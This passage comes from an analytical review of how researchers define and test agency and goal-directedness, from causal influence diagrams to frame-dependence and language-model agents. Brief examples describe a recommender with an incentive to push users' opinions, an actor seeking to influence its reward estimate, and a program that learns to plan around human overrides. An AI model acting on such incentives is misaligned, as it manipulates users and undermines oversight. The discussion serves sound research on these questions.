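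They also fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies received a training signal from every *token*, or piece of text, in each example, and others from only one or ten tokens chosen at random. A classifier trained on these copies' internal activity could also sort copies trained on different problems, and it placed the ten-token copies between the other two kinds. The training method therefore leaves a recognisable trace inside the network, but it is much less clear that the trace has anything to do with goals. A copy that learns from one random token per example is still learning to predict text from less information, and there is no obvious reason why it should look further ahead.

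### The lookup-table objection

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument against judging minds by behaviour. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies by looking up what comes next. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own, only that of the people who wrote the list. The same argument applies to agency. A table could list the best move from every position in a grid for each of the four balloons. A triangle that followed the table would move exactly like one that planned its route, so *Agents and Devices* and MEG would have to give the two triangles the same score.

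An instrumentalist, who treats beliefs and desires as tools for prediction, can accept this. The triangle still goes to the balloon if someone puts it down somewhere else, so treating the balloon as its goal is a good way to predict where it will be in 20 steps. McGregor and colleagues defend a cautious version of this view, which they call "as-if" agency. They study when a system behaves as though it were an agent and leave open whether a true agent needs something more. They argue that even people who deny that a thermostat is an agent should want to know in what sense it acts like one.

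The instrumentalist can add that very large tables can't be built. If a system receives one of two signals at each step, a table covering every sequence of 30 signals needs about a billion entries, and one covering 300 would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real system that does well over long and varied histories must therefore be calculating something. This is a good reason to think that a capable AI system isn't a table, but it doesn't answer Block's objection in principle. If two systems can behave identically while only one of them plans, then whether a system plans depends on how it works internally. Someone who thinks that agency requires planning will therefore not accept any behavioural test as conclusive.

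Testers never see everything that a system would do. For example, one mouse may have memorised the turns that lead to the cheese while another follows the smell. Both take the same route as long as the cheese stays in place, so an observer who only watches will give them the same score. Moving the cheese would show the difference, because only the second mouse would change its route.

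## Can changing the consequences of its actions reveal an agent?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The definition is based on experiments that change those effects, such as moving the cheese to find out whether a mouse has memorised its route or is following the smell. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also produces an outcome very effectively, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

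Powers's test disturbs a variable from outside, whereas Kenton and colleagues' causal test changes what the system's own actions do. A thermostat passes Powers's test, but Kenton and colleagues would ask what it does if the heater starts to cool the room.

### A mouse on ice

A *causal model* is a graph of variables and arrows that shows what would change if a variable were set from outside. Setting a variable this way is an *intervention*. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing its needle down does not cause rain, so the graph has no arrow from the needle to the rain.

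In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and goes left or right without seeing where the cheese is. The floor is icy, so 75 per cent of the time the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. The mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it goes right and 0.30 if it goes left.

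The choice, the position and the cheese are *object-level variables*, which take a value in each trial. Each also has a *mechanism variable*, which describes how it depends on its causes. The mechanisms here are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the rule for placing the cheese. Causal models usually assume that changing one mechanism does not change the others. Making the floor icier should not change where the experimenter puts the cheese, but it may well change the mouse's decision rule. Kenton and colleagues look for agents where the assumption fails in this way.

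If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time, going right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, so a mouse that learns will switch to going left. It should also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice carries it to the wrong side 75 per cent of the time. If the experimenter makes both changes, going right is best again. A small change may not reveal whether the mouse learns. If the mouse reaches its chosen side 60 per cent of the time instead of 75, going right still succeeds 58 per cent of the time, so even a mouse that fully understood the change would keep going right.

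The mouse also needs a way to find out what has changed, so the experimenter keeps the new conditions in place over many trials and waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle. Moving the cheese in a single trial would show nothing, because this mouse can learn only from earlier trials.

### From experiments to a diagram

Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm:

1. Take each pair of variables, including the mechanisms. Hold everything else fixed, change one of the pair and draw an arrow if the other responds.
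2. For each arrow from the mechanism of *A* to the mechanism of *B*, cut *A* off from everything it affects. Check that *B*'s mechanism still responds.
3. Cut *B* off from everything it affects, and check that the response stops.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, label *A* a *utility*, meaning something that an agent values for itself, and label *B* a *decision*.
5. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if these arrows connect them.

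The result is an *influence diagram*, a graph that shows who decides what and which outcomes they are trying to bring about. In the example, the mouse's decision rule responds both to the ice and to where the cheese is placed. But if the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to care about slipping. The algorithm therefore labels the cheese a utility and treats the mouse's position only as a means of getting it. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, by contrast, cannot always distinguish a means from an end.

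Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm produces the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Every agent chooses a best policy after each intervention, given what the other agents do.
- An agent that has several equally good policies always breaks the tie in the same way, so it never switches for no reason.
- Each agent's decisions affect its own utilities, and the links between decisions and utilities do not join separate agents together.
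- Only decisions have mechanisms that respond in the way the two checks require.
- The tester can impose any fixed relationship between a variable and its causes.

The theorem therefore shows that the algorithm can find the agents in a system that already consists of ideal decision-makers. The fourth assumption takes for granted that responding in the required way makes something an agent, so the theorem does not show this. The algorithm can still find decisions under weaker conditions, but it may also mislabel other things as decisions.

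Two of the paper's examples show what happens when the third assumption fails. If a person and a robot share a goal, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent. It can also miss an agent, such as a manager who pays bonuses out of somebody else's budget and benefits only if the staff respond by working harder. Her choice affects her own goal only by changing other people's policies, so the algorithm would treat it as a chance event.

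The first of these errors raises the question of when several agents really form one. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) approach this question by asking whether a group's joint actions can be viewed as rational and goal-directed. They are concerned that simple AI agents might together form a collective agent with goals that none of them has separately.

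### Correcting earlier diagrams

Researchers use influence diagrams to work out what an AI system has an incentive to do, so a mistake in the diagram can make a dangerous design look safe. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues considered a content recommender that might push its users towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. They proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. Their diagram implied that the system would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

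Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the predictions come from. If developers train the predictor on past clicks, its predictions reflect how people's opinions shifted after they saw recommended content. If people reacted differently, the predictions would change and the system would adapt its recommendations. Everitt and colleagues probably had a different kind of predictor in mind, but their diagram looks the same for both kinds unless the mechanisms are added.

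In another example, a common way of training AI systems by reward, an *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* estimates the reward that each action will bring. The algorithm finds two agents, an actor that seeks a high estimate from the critic and a critic that seeks accurate estimates. When the effects of actions on the world change, the critic changes its estimates, and the actor responds to the new estimates rather than directly to the change. One natural diagram treats only the critic as an agent. Since the critic's only goal is accuracy, that diagram wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

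A third diagram described a program whose decisions a human can override. It showed the program's policy as an ordinary variable, which made it look as if the program could see each override before deciding. Treating the policy as a mechanism makes clear that the program can learn how overrides usually work and plan for them, without having information about whether one is about to happen.

Kenton and colleagues worked out these results by reasoning about the systems' designs. The examples are good evidence that the definition helps people think clearly about systems they already understand, but they do not test whether people can use it to find agents in unfamiliar systems.

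### Stones, thermostats and Go programs

A falling stone is clearly not an agent by this test. Putting a mattress where the stone will land prevents a dent in the ground but doesn't change how the stone falls.

The thermostat also fails this test. Suppose the room is at 18 degrees, the dial is at 20, and someone has replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat switches the cooler on and leaves it on as the room gets colder. Its rule stays the same although its action now has the opposite effect. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that an existing thermostat is not an agent.

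Ashby's homeostat does better, because reversing one of its connections makes it search for new settings until it is stable again. It fits the informal definition but would probably fail the full algorithm. If someone disconnected a unit's output and held its magnet at the limit, the unit would keep changing its settings to no effect, whereas the algorithm requires it to stop adapting. That requirement seems too strict, since a real animal might also keep trying things that no longer work.

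A bacterium with an inherited rule for swimming towards sugar would keep swimming towards it even if the sugar became poisonous, though its descendants might evolve a different rule. On this definition, the bacterium may therefore differ from the thermostat only in having evolved rather than been designed.

Suppose the rules of Go change so that the player with less territory wins. A Go network with frozen parameters will keep surrounding territory and lose. Kenton and colleagues say this is why a policy produced by training is generally not an agent. A program that searches ahead could choose different moves if it had the new rules, but someone would have to edit its code to supply them. It isn't clear whether this edit informs the program of the change or turns it into a different program. If any edit counts as informing it, rewiring a thermostat to suit its new cooler would count as informing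 the thermostat. This problem doesn't arise with a person, because the tester can explain the new rules.

### Is the agent the product or its maker?

If the thermostat's designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have designed a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. They also count a training process as an agent even when the policy it produces is not one. They argue that tests for goal-directed behaviour often need to include the creation process, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

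Including the maker helps to explain why a frozen Go program is so good at winning, but it makes the definition very broad. Suppose a plumber chose the rock that blocks a pipe. If the pipe had been wider, she would have chosen a bigger rock, so the rock and the plumber together count as an agent, even though the rock contributes nothing to the adaptation. This approach can therefore show that an agent was involved in producing something without showing that the product is an agent.

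It also makes the verdict depend on how the system came about. Biehl and Virgo contrast this with their own approach, which looks for an interpretation of a machine as it is now. They would treat two identical thermostats alike even if one came from a factory and the other fell together by chance. That seems right if we know the wiring, since it determines what each thermostat will do next. History is useful when we don't know the wiring. For example, if we know that a network was trained to win at Go, we can predict that it will usually play good moves without examining its parameters, but that prediction becomes unreliable when the game differs from the one it trained on.

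In the discussion of the researchers' online summary, also called *Discovering Agents*, a reader raised a similar problem by asking whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A co-author of the paper replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, just as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He distinguished such cases from "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. He counted humans as proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but thought an ant probably would not quite qualify.

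Measuring how quickly adaptation happens is more informative. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues contrast a person who feels cold and puts on a coat with a species that may grow warmer fur over many generations, and they suggest testing systems over different timescales. A tester could then report that a frozen Go program does not adapt during a game but that its training process would produce a different program within days. This identifies what adapts, which is more useful than deciding whether to call the program and its training process a single agent.

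These tests don't establish whose goal a system pursues. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, an agent must adapt its behaviour, but its goal can come from somebody else. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a paper about deception by language models, instead defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective. It argues that a deceptive model's objective could come entirely from its training and prompt, and that no existing experiment rules this out. A system could therefore pass every test for adaptation and still not meet that definition.

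### What a tester would need

The tester has to decide in advance which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues object that the theory has no rule for this. When they describe a mouse with the same causal structure as the one on the ice but label none of the variables as mechanisms, the algorithm no longer finds an agent.

Kenton and colleagues offer a method for situations that repeat, such as a gambler choosing between slot machines many times. Each choice and payout is an object-level variable, while the gambler's decision rule and each machine's odds persist between rounds, so they are mechanisms. Payouts in earlier rounds change the decision rule, which produces an arrow from the odds to the rule. This works well for slow learners, but a critic in the online discussion points out that people can change their decision rule after a single event, which blurs the distinction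 between what happens in a round and what persists between rounds.

The number of experiments is another obstacle. The basic algorithm may have to test each ordered pair of variables under every combination of the other variables' settings. The mouse example has six variables and so 30 ordered pairs, which would mean up to 480 comparisons if each variable had only two settings. With 20 such variables, there would be up to about 100 million. More efficient methods exist, but they need further assumptions. The author who replied to the readers estimated that the number of experiments grows with the square of the number of variables, but this accounts only for the growth in pairs. The same author accepted that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment, and said the work's main value was to clarify concepts by describing an experiment that is possible in principle.

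The algorithm also gives only a yes-or-no answer. Suppose the cheese moves to the left and one mouse learns to go left 80 per cent of the time. It then succeeds 62 per cent of the time, 8 percentage points below the best possible result. A mouse that never changes its policy falls 40 points short. *Agency from a causal perspective* proposes using such shortfalls to measure how effectively a system adapts, along with how fast it adapts and how many kinds of change it can handle. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that varying the conditions could also improve maximum entropy goal-directedness as a measure, because a system's true goal should still predict its behaviour when conditions change, unlike a goal that merely happened to fit.

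In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on parts of this definition to define *functional agency*. It requires a system to act towards an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. Each requirement comes in degrees. They exclude the thermostat but include a robotic gripper that changes its grip when one of its fingers becomes less responsive. The gripper is a good example of what Kenton and colleagues had in mind, because the same command now has a different effect. However, Miehling and colleagues assign the degrees by judgement rather than measuring them.

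In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt use changes in an agent's decisions to work out what its policy reveals about the world. Their algorithm mixes two sets of conditions in different proportions and finds the mix at which the best decision changes. Suppose a mouse can stay where it is and eat a crumb worth 60 per cent as much as the cheese, or cross the ice to where the cheese should be. The tester removes the cheese in some trials and lets the mouse learn how often. If the mouse crosses only when the cheese is there more than 80 per cent of the time, its chance of crossing without slipping must be 0.6 / 0.8, or 75 per cent. The tester can calculate this without examining the ice, but has to know how much the mouse values the crumb.

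Language-model agents are easier to test by changing the information they are given than by changing the effects of their actions. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) describes a test that changes the fact that should determine an action, then checks that the action changes with it and that irrelevant details make no difference. In one task, the model has to find the file responsible for a reported software fault. The paper does not claim that models that pass are agents, and it is right not to, because a thermostat would pass a similar test by responding to the temperature and ignoring the colour of the walls.

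Even a tester with unlimited time would have to choose which variables to include. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. If the model includes all three, the algorithm labels the blueprint a decision and the correctness of the readings a utility. It labels the thermometer a decision if the tester leaves out the blueprint, and a utility if the tester leaves out the readings instead. Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable, since someone did decide to make that thermometer. But a tester who did not know about the designer could easily conclude that the thermometer was the agent.

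## Does the answer depend on choices the observer makes?

Under Kenton and colleagues' test, whether the thermometer counts as an agent depends on which other variables the tester includes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every test of agency has a similar problem. To measure a system's agency, they say, the tester must first choose a *reference frame*, which specifies the system's boundary, the relevant variables, the goals it could have and what counts as adapting.

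### Four choices

Abel and colleagues start from a version of the 2009 conditions, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before judging whether a system meets any of the four conditions.

They illustrate the choice of boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Someone feeling their way across a dark room uses the stick almost as part of their hand, so we might draw the boundary around the person alone or around both. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, the boundary usually lies inside the body. The online discussion *The definition of self* quotes Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, which assigns a robot's motors and an animal's muscles to the environment. A biologist who draws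 the boundary at the skin would count the muscles as part of the animal instead.

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that moving the boundary can change what researchers calculate about an agent. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a program receives one of two equally likely pictures and has only one move, which earns 1 point with the first picture and 0 with the second. But a processing step first shrinks the picture, which erases the difference between the two, so the program always predicts a reward of 0.5.

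The program earns 0.5 on average whether the shrinking is counted as part of the environment or part of the program, but the average reward that a standard formula guarantees depends on that choice. If the shrinking is part of the environment, there is only one picture, its reward is random, and a prediction of 0.5 is exactly right, so the formula guarantees an average of at least 0.5. If it is part of the program, there are two pictures and the prediction is off by half a point for each. The formula then guarantees only an average of at least −0.5, which is useless because no reward is below 0.

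The best possible policy can also change with the boundary. Suppose a program has to guess simulated coin tosses, which a computer produces by following a fixed rule from a starting number. If the boundary lets the agent see that number, the best policy wins every time. Otherwise it wins half the time. A program that wins half its guesses is therefore optimal under one boundary and far from optimal under the other, which is a problem for any test that compares a system with the best possible performance. However, Jiang also points out that the average reward a given policy earns does not depend on the boundary. Anyone can measure it by running the policy repeatedly.

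Abel and colleagues anticipate the reply that a different boundary defines a different system. That reply seems right, since the answer for a person can reasonably differ from the answer for a person with a stick. They therefore also rely on the other three conditions.

A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement, unlike a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. For harder cases, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' finding that the answer depends on the choice of causal variables.

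Observers can attribute goals to systems too easily. Abel and colleagues note that even a broken thermostat with a constant output can be said to want 20 degrees, and that a rock could be said to want to convince everyone it is a rock. Researchers who try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour face a similar problem. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with anything the system does, because it makes every action equally good. An observer needs some further principle to exclude such goals.

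Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes count. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A frozen Go network plays different moves in different positions, so it is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change of policy does.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical, and they don't give a formal proof or define a reference frame mathematically. Their conclusion covers any measurement of any system's agency, but some of the supporting claims are much weaker. For the source of action, they claim only that in some cases two plausible sets of variables give opposite answers. Even if all four conditions depend on the frame, the overall verdict may be the same in every sensible frame. For example, a stone that fails to adapt in every sensible frame is not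 an agent, wherever we draw its boundary.

### One world divided in two ways

A *Cartesian frame* is a table that divides a set of possible worlds between an agent and its environment. The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the possible states of the environment, and each entry is the world that results. In a set of slides, Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, gives the example of someone who decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather:

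| Person's options | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| No umbrella | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, a paper with the same title, define an operation that swaps the rows and columns:

| Weather's options | Umbrella | No umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, rain |
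| Sun | Umbrella, sun | No umbrella, sun |

The four possible worlds are the same, but now the weather is the agent and the person is its environment. The definition of a frame allows this.

An observer can also move the boundary between agent and environment instead of swapping the two. Garrabrant and his co-authors discuss a corporation, which we can treat as one agent or as several departments. Suppose the sales and finance departments each have two options, and the market either rises or falls, which makes eight possible worlds. If the whole company is the agent, the table has four rows and two columns. If sales alone is the agent, finance becomes part of the environment and the table has two rows and four columns.

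Some frames nevertheless capture a real difference between the two sides. Suppose the person can look out of the window before deciding. They now have two more options, to carry the umbrella only if it rains or only if it is sunny. By Garrabrant's definition, an agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it has an option that works like the first when the fact is true and like the second when it is false. The person can therefore observe rain. The weather can't observe the umbrella, because it has no option to rain only if the person carries the umbrella.

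This gives us a reason to treat the person as the agent, though a thermostat can observe a cold room in the same sense. A tester also can't learn a system's options from the table, because whoever writes it must already know that the person could have left the umbrella at home.

### Does a choice of frame make agency subjective?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. They point out that a mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow. An observer who knows that the yellow thing is cheese can then describe the mouse's goal as finding cheese, even though nothing in the mouse's brain represents cheese.

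Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. A second classifier, given only the networks' raw parameters, did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. They infer that networks do not encode goals directly. But the two tasks were different, and each was easy enough for a network to learn perfectly, so running a network on examples from both would probably have shown which one it had learned. The experiment therefore shows that it is hard to identify a network's task from its raw parameters, which is weaker evidence against an objective difference.

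Velocity in physics also depends on a frame of reference. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second relative to a train moving at 30 metres per second, the passenger's velocity relative to the ground is 31 metres per second. This doesn't make velocity subjective, because observers who use the same frame get the same number, and a simple rule converts between frames. Observers on the train and on the ground also agree that the passenger gets 1 metre closer to the driver every second.

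Measures of agency can achieve the first kind of agreement. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) requires a tester to specify what counts as outside the system, what counts as an object, how far ahead to look, and what the system does to maintain itself, and it compares systems only when these choices match. The time horizon matters because a heater barely changes a room's temperature in one second but changes it a lot in an hour. Two testers who both choose an hour should agree.

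Nobody has a general rule for converting a judgment about agency from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues' informal definition of a frame is too imprecise to derive one from. A few quantities stay the same across frames, such as the average reward of a fixed policy in Jiang's work, but we can't use that average to determine whether the policy belongs to an agent.

The comparison with velocity fails because the train and the ground are equally good frames for measuring velocity, while some frames for judging agency are plainly bad. A tester can therefore rule out some frames. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but that doesn't follow from the fact that someone has to choose. A temperature reading depends on where we put the thermometer, yet next to the radiator is still a bad place to measure the temperature of a room. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that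 measures of goal-directedness may be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) asks whether AI researchers need the concept of an agent. Gardner and Baulin call a system "agentic" if it seems to pursue goals, and reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, probably only organisms at present. They argue that words such as "belief" and "goal" add nothing precise to a description of the calculations inside a neural network, and may lead engineers to imitate people when other designs would work better. For example, ant colonies and swarms of simple robots can solve problems without a central decision-maker.

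The warning about imitation is reasonable, but describing the calculations does not make it redundant to describe the goal. Even if we could describe a thirsty person entirely in terms of nerve cells, "she wants a drink" would still help us predict that she will walk to the kitchen. Studying whole systems still requires choosing a boundary. Gardner and Baulin admit that it is hard to say where a distributed system ends or to measure its collective properties.

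### Rules for choosing a frame

Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance might provide a rule, which is to choose the frame that best predicts or explains what the system does. This rule excludes the reward of zero, because a goal that makes every action equally good doesn't help predict which one the system will take. It also rules out treating the weather as an agent, since assuming that the weather has goals doesn't improve forecasts.

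But judging descriptions only by how well they predict favours the most detailed one available, such as a complete list of a Go network's parameters. The rule therefore has to consider a description's simplicity as well as its accuracy.

Preferring simple descriptions rules out goals that just list everything a system did, but the observer still has other choices to make. A mouse that loves cheese and always takes the best route to it behaves exactly like one that hates cheese and always makes the worst possible choice. The second description is absurd but hardly longer than the first. Abel and colleagues cite a 2018 paper on this problem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. To reject the cheese-hating mouse, we have to assume that animals are usually competent at getting what they want. That is a good assumption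 about mice, since evolution tends to eliminate incompetent ones, but it may not hold for an unfamiliar machine.

A tester can also check whether the verdict changes with the frame by listing the reasonable frames in advance, applying the same test in each, and reporting where the results differ. A person planning a journey should count as an agent with or without their suitcase, and a stone shouldn't count with or without its moss. The verdict on the thermostat changes with the definition of adaptation, and saying so is more informative than a yes or no. The check should also catch cases like the one in *Agents and Devices*, where the odds for one triangle reversed when the testers allowed its goal to change.

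Agreement among frames is only as reliable as the list, since every frame might omit the same important variable, such as the thermometer's designer. Still, critics can add missing frames to a published list, which they can't do when a tester reports a single verdict without stating the frame.

### A condition based on information processing

Brett Kagan and his co-authors, in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. They propose a condition that every agent must meet, based on how a system transforms its inputs. They distinguish three classes:

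- Class I systems react without memory. The output is the input multiplied by some factor, which may vary over time but not because of the input.
- Class II systems have memory, so their output also depends on past inputs, but the rule that combines past and present stays fixed.
- Class III systems change the rule itself in response to their own earlier outputs.

Kagan and his co-authors hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. They illustrate the classes with three simulated devices: a simple switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received), and a memristor that also slowly adjusts its sensitivity. When they applied a regularly varying signal and plotted output against input, the switch produced two straight lines. The ordinary memristor traced the same loop repeatedly, which indicates memory. The adaptive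 memristor's loop drifted, which indicates that the relationship between input and output was changing.

In another test, they gradually raised the signal's frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and estimated each device's sensitivity over successive four-second windows. The ordinary memristor's sensitivity settled at a constant value, while the adaptive one's rose clearly after about 30 to 40 seconds.

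The three devices behave differently, but the line between Class II and Class III depends on how we describe them. Suppose a device multiplies each input by 4, and halves this multiplier whenever its output exceeds 5. If every input is 3, the outputs are 12, 6, 3 and 3. We can say the device changed its rule from "multiply by 4" to "multiply by 2" and then "multiply by 1", which puts it in Class III. Or we can say it always followed one rule, "multiply by the stored number, then halve that number if the output exceeds 5", which puts it in Class II. Abel and colleagues describe this choice about adaptation.

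Kagan and his co-authors treat the ordinary memristor's changing resistance as memory under a fixed rule, because the rule's form and parameters stay the same. They treat the adaptive memristor's changing sensitivity as a change of rule. But the adaptive memristor also follows fixed equations if we count its sensitivity as part of its internal state, so the same reasoning would put it in Class II. They also list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineering term for on/off control. Their simulated thermostat does not settle which class is right, because it switches between two multipliers on a fixed schedule, whereas a real thermostat switches in response to the temperature.

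They could separate the two classes by speed, treating fast changes as memory and slow ones as changes of rule. That would be sensible and fit their examples, but the tester would have to choose the cutoff. The measurements also rely on records of inputs and outputs, even though Kagan and his co-authors object to judging agency by behaviour alone. These records can reveal only changes that happen during the recording. A device that took a week to adjust its sensitivity would look like an ordinary memristor in a simulation as short as one of theirs, which lasted 130 seconds.

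## Are AI systems built on language models agents?

The same language model can be part of different systems, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the model" is an agent. The answer may differ between a bare model that continues a text, a chat assistant that answers one message, a language-model agent that works on a task with tools, and a group of such agents that exchange messages. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium about philosophy and AI, Facal (2026) notes that people now speak of conversational, multimodal and decision-making agents, and finds a tension between this usage and the philosophical meaning of the word.

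### A model that only continues text

A bare language model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next in a text. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's parameters stay the same throughout.

Each token a language model generates returns to it as input, which forms a loop, but negative feedback also needs a goal state that the loop approaches. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that a model has no goal state of its own, because it can often find its mistakes when asked but never does so unprompted. This evidence is now weaker, because the "reasoning" models they also describe can correct themselves halfway through a text. Developers train these models to write out a plan and check it before answering.

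There is better evidence that a bare model contains a model of something else. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello developed a representation of the board, which influenced its predictions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models have internal representations, but treat dispositions to act as a separate question. That seems right, because a system can have internal representations without having dispositions to act.

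A bare model has a very clean statistical boundary. Everything that can affect the next token is in the text, so once you have the text, knowing who wrote it tells you nothing more about that token. A pocket calculator has the same kind of boundary, because its output depends only on which keys were pressed. The model has a weaker claim to being an agent if agents must maintain their own boundaries. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard even to say whether the system would be the text, the operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing.

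Behavioural tests for agency need a candidate goal to check the system's behaviour against. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung says that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex language model is to assume that it has the goal of predicting text accurately. Yet he denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, because there is no state it keeps seeking or maintaining. The same is true of a bare language model, so his argument should also rule out its having the goal of predicting text. A tester also can't use the model's own output as the goal, since any system succeeds perfectly at doing whatever it does.

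The causal test is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. During a bare model's training, its predictions have no effect on the text it is predicting. If the model predicts "purple" after "elephants don't play", the next word in the training text is still "chess". Developers could train it on other texts and get different predictions, but in Kenton and colleagues' view, that would show that the training process adapts, not the finished model. This conclusion follows from how the system works, so no experiment is needed.

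### A chat assistant that answers one message

Developers turn a bare model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people rate highly. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that this last step could be what makes the system an agent. Both kinds of training produce systems that respond selectively to their inputs, which is enough for agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske's standard. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to *instrumental value*, the value that an output has because of what it leads to.

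Suppose a user asks a question that could mean two things. An assistant that answers immediately is right half the time and receives an average reward of 0.5. If it asks for clarification instead, it receives no reward for that message but 0.9 for the next one. Training favours the immediate answer if each message is rewarded separately, but favours asking for clarification if the whole conversation is rewarded. Butlin counts systems trained on whole-conversation rewards as agents because they exploit the effects of their outputs on their later inputs.

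An assistant that answers only one message receives no later input except its own tokens. These can still have instrumental value, as when a reasoning model writes down an intermediate result and then uses it. Whether writing them counts as acting on an environment depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the text is outside the system, the assistant acts on its environment with every token. If the text is inside, the assistant produces one output and gets no feedback on its effects.

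The evidence on whether language models pursue goals in conversation is old and mostly negative. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* cites a 2023 finding that models did not aim at any outcome over multiple turns of dialogue, and several reports that they failed to ask clarifying questions. Newer training may have changed this. A single answer is not enough to run Powers's test, because the assistant has no chance to oppose a later disturbance.

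### A language-model agent at work

The harness of an agent that repairs software lets it run the program's tests and read the results. A tester could therefore break a part that the agent has already repaired and see whether the agent repairs it again.

Tom Everitt and colleagues ran a similar experiment with simulated blocks in their 2025 study of goal-directedness. They asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks, made it collapse at a preset height, and recorded whether each model started again or gave up. Some models rebuilt much more than others. In another task, each action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted the models. The two best models still built the towers they had planned about as well as when building was their only task. These results are evidence of control by feedback, which a thermostat also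 has.

Correction matters more as tasks get longer. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine an agent that bakes a cake with 98 per cent accuracy and still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If every step has a 2 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake is 36 per cent. If the agent notices and repairs half its mistakes, the chance of finishing with no uncorrected mistakes rises to about 60 per cent.

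For the causal test, suppose someone alters a tool so that its command for saving a file deletes the file instead. An agent that checks the folder will find the file missing and may save its work another way. If a policy maps everything a system has received so far to its next action, then neither the agent's parameters nor its policy has changed, because the agent has applied the same rule to a longer history. If its developers later train it on thousands of such failures, both will change.

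Taken literally, Kenton and colleagues' definition requires a change of policy, so the agent with fixed parameters fails. But their method for repeated situations counts a gambler as adapting when earlier payouts change how the gambler picks a machine, and by that standard the agent passes. The second result is more sensible, because we say that a person who finds a door locked and tries another has adapted, even though their brain followed the same physical laws throughout.

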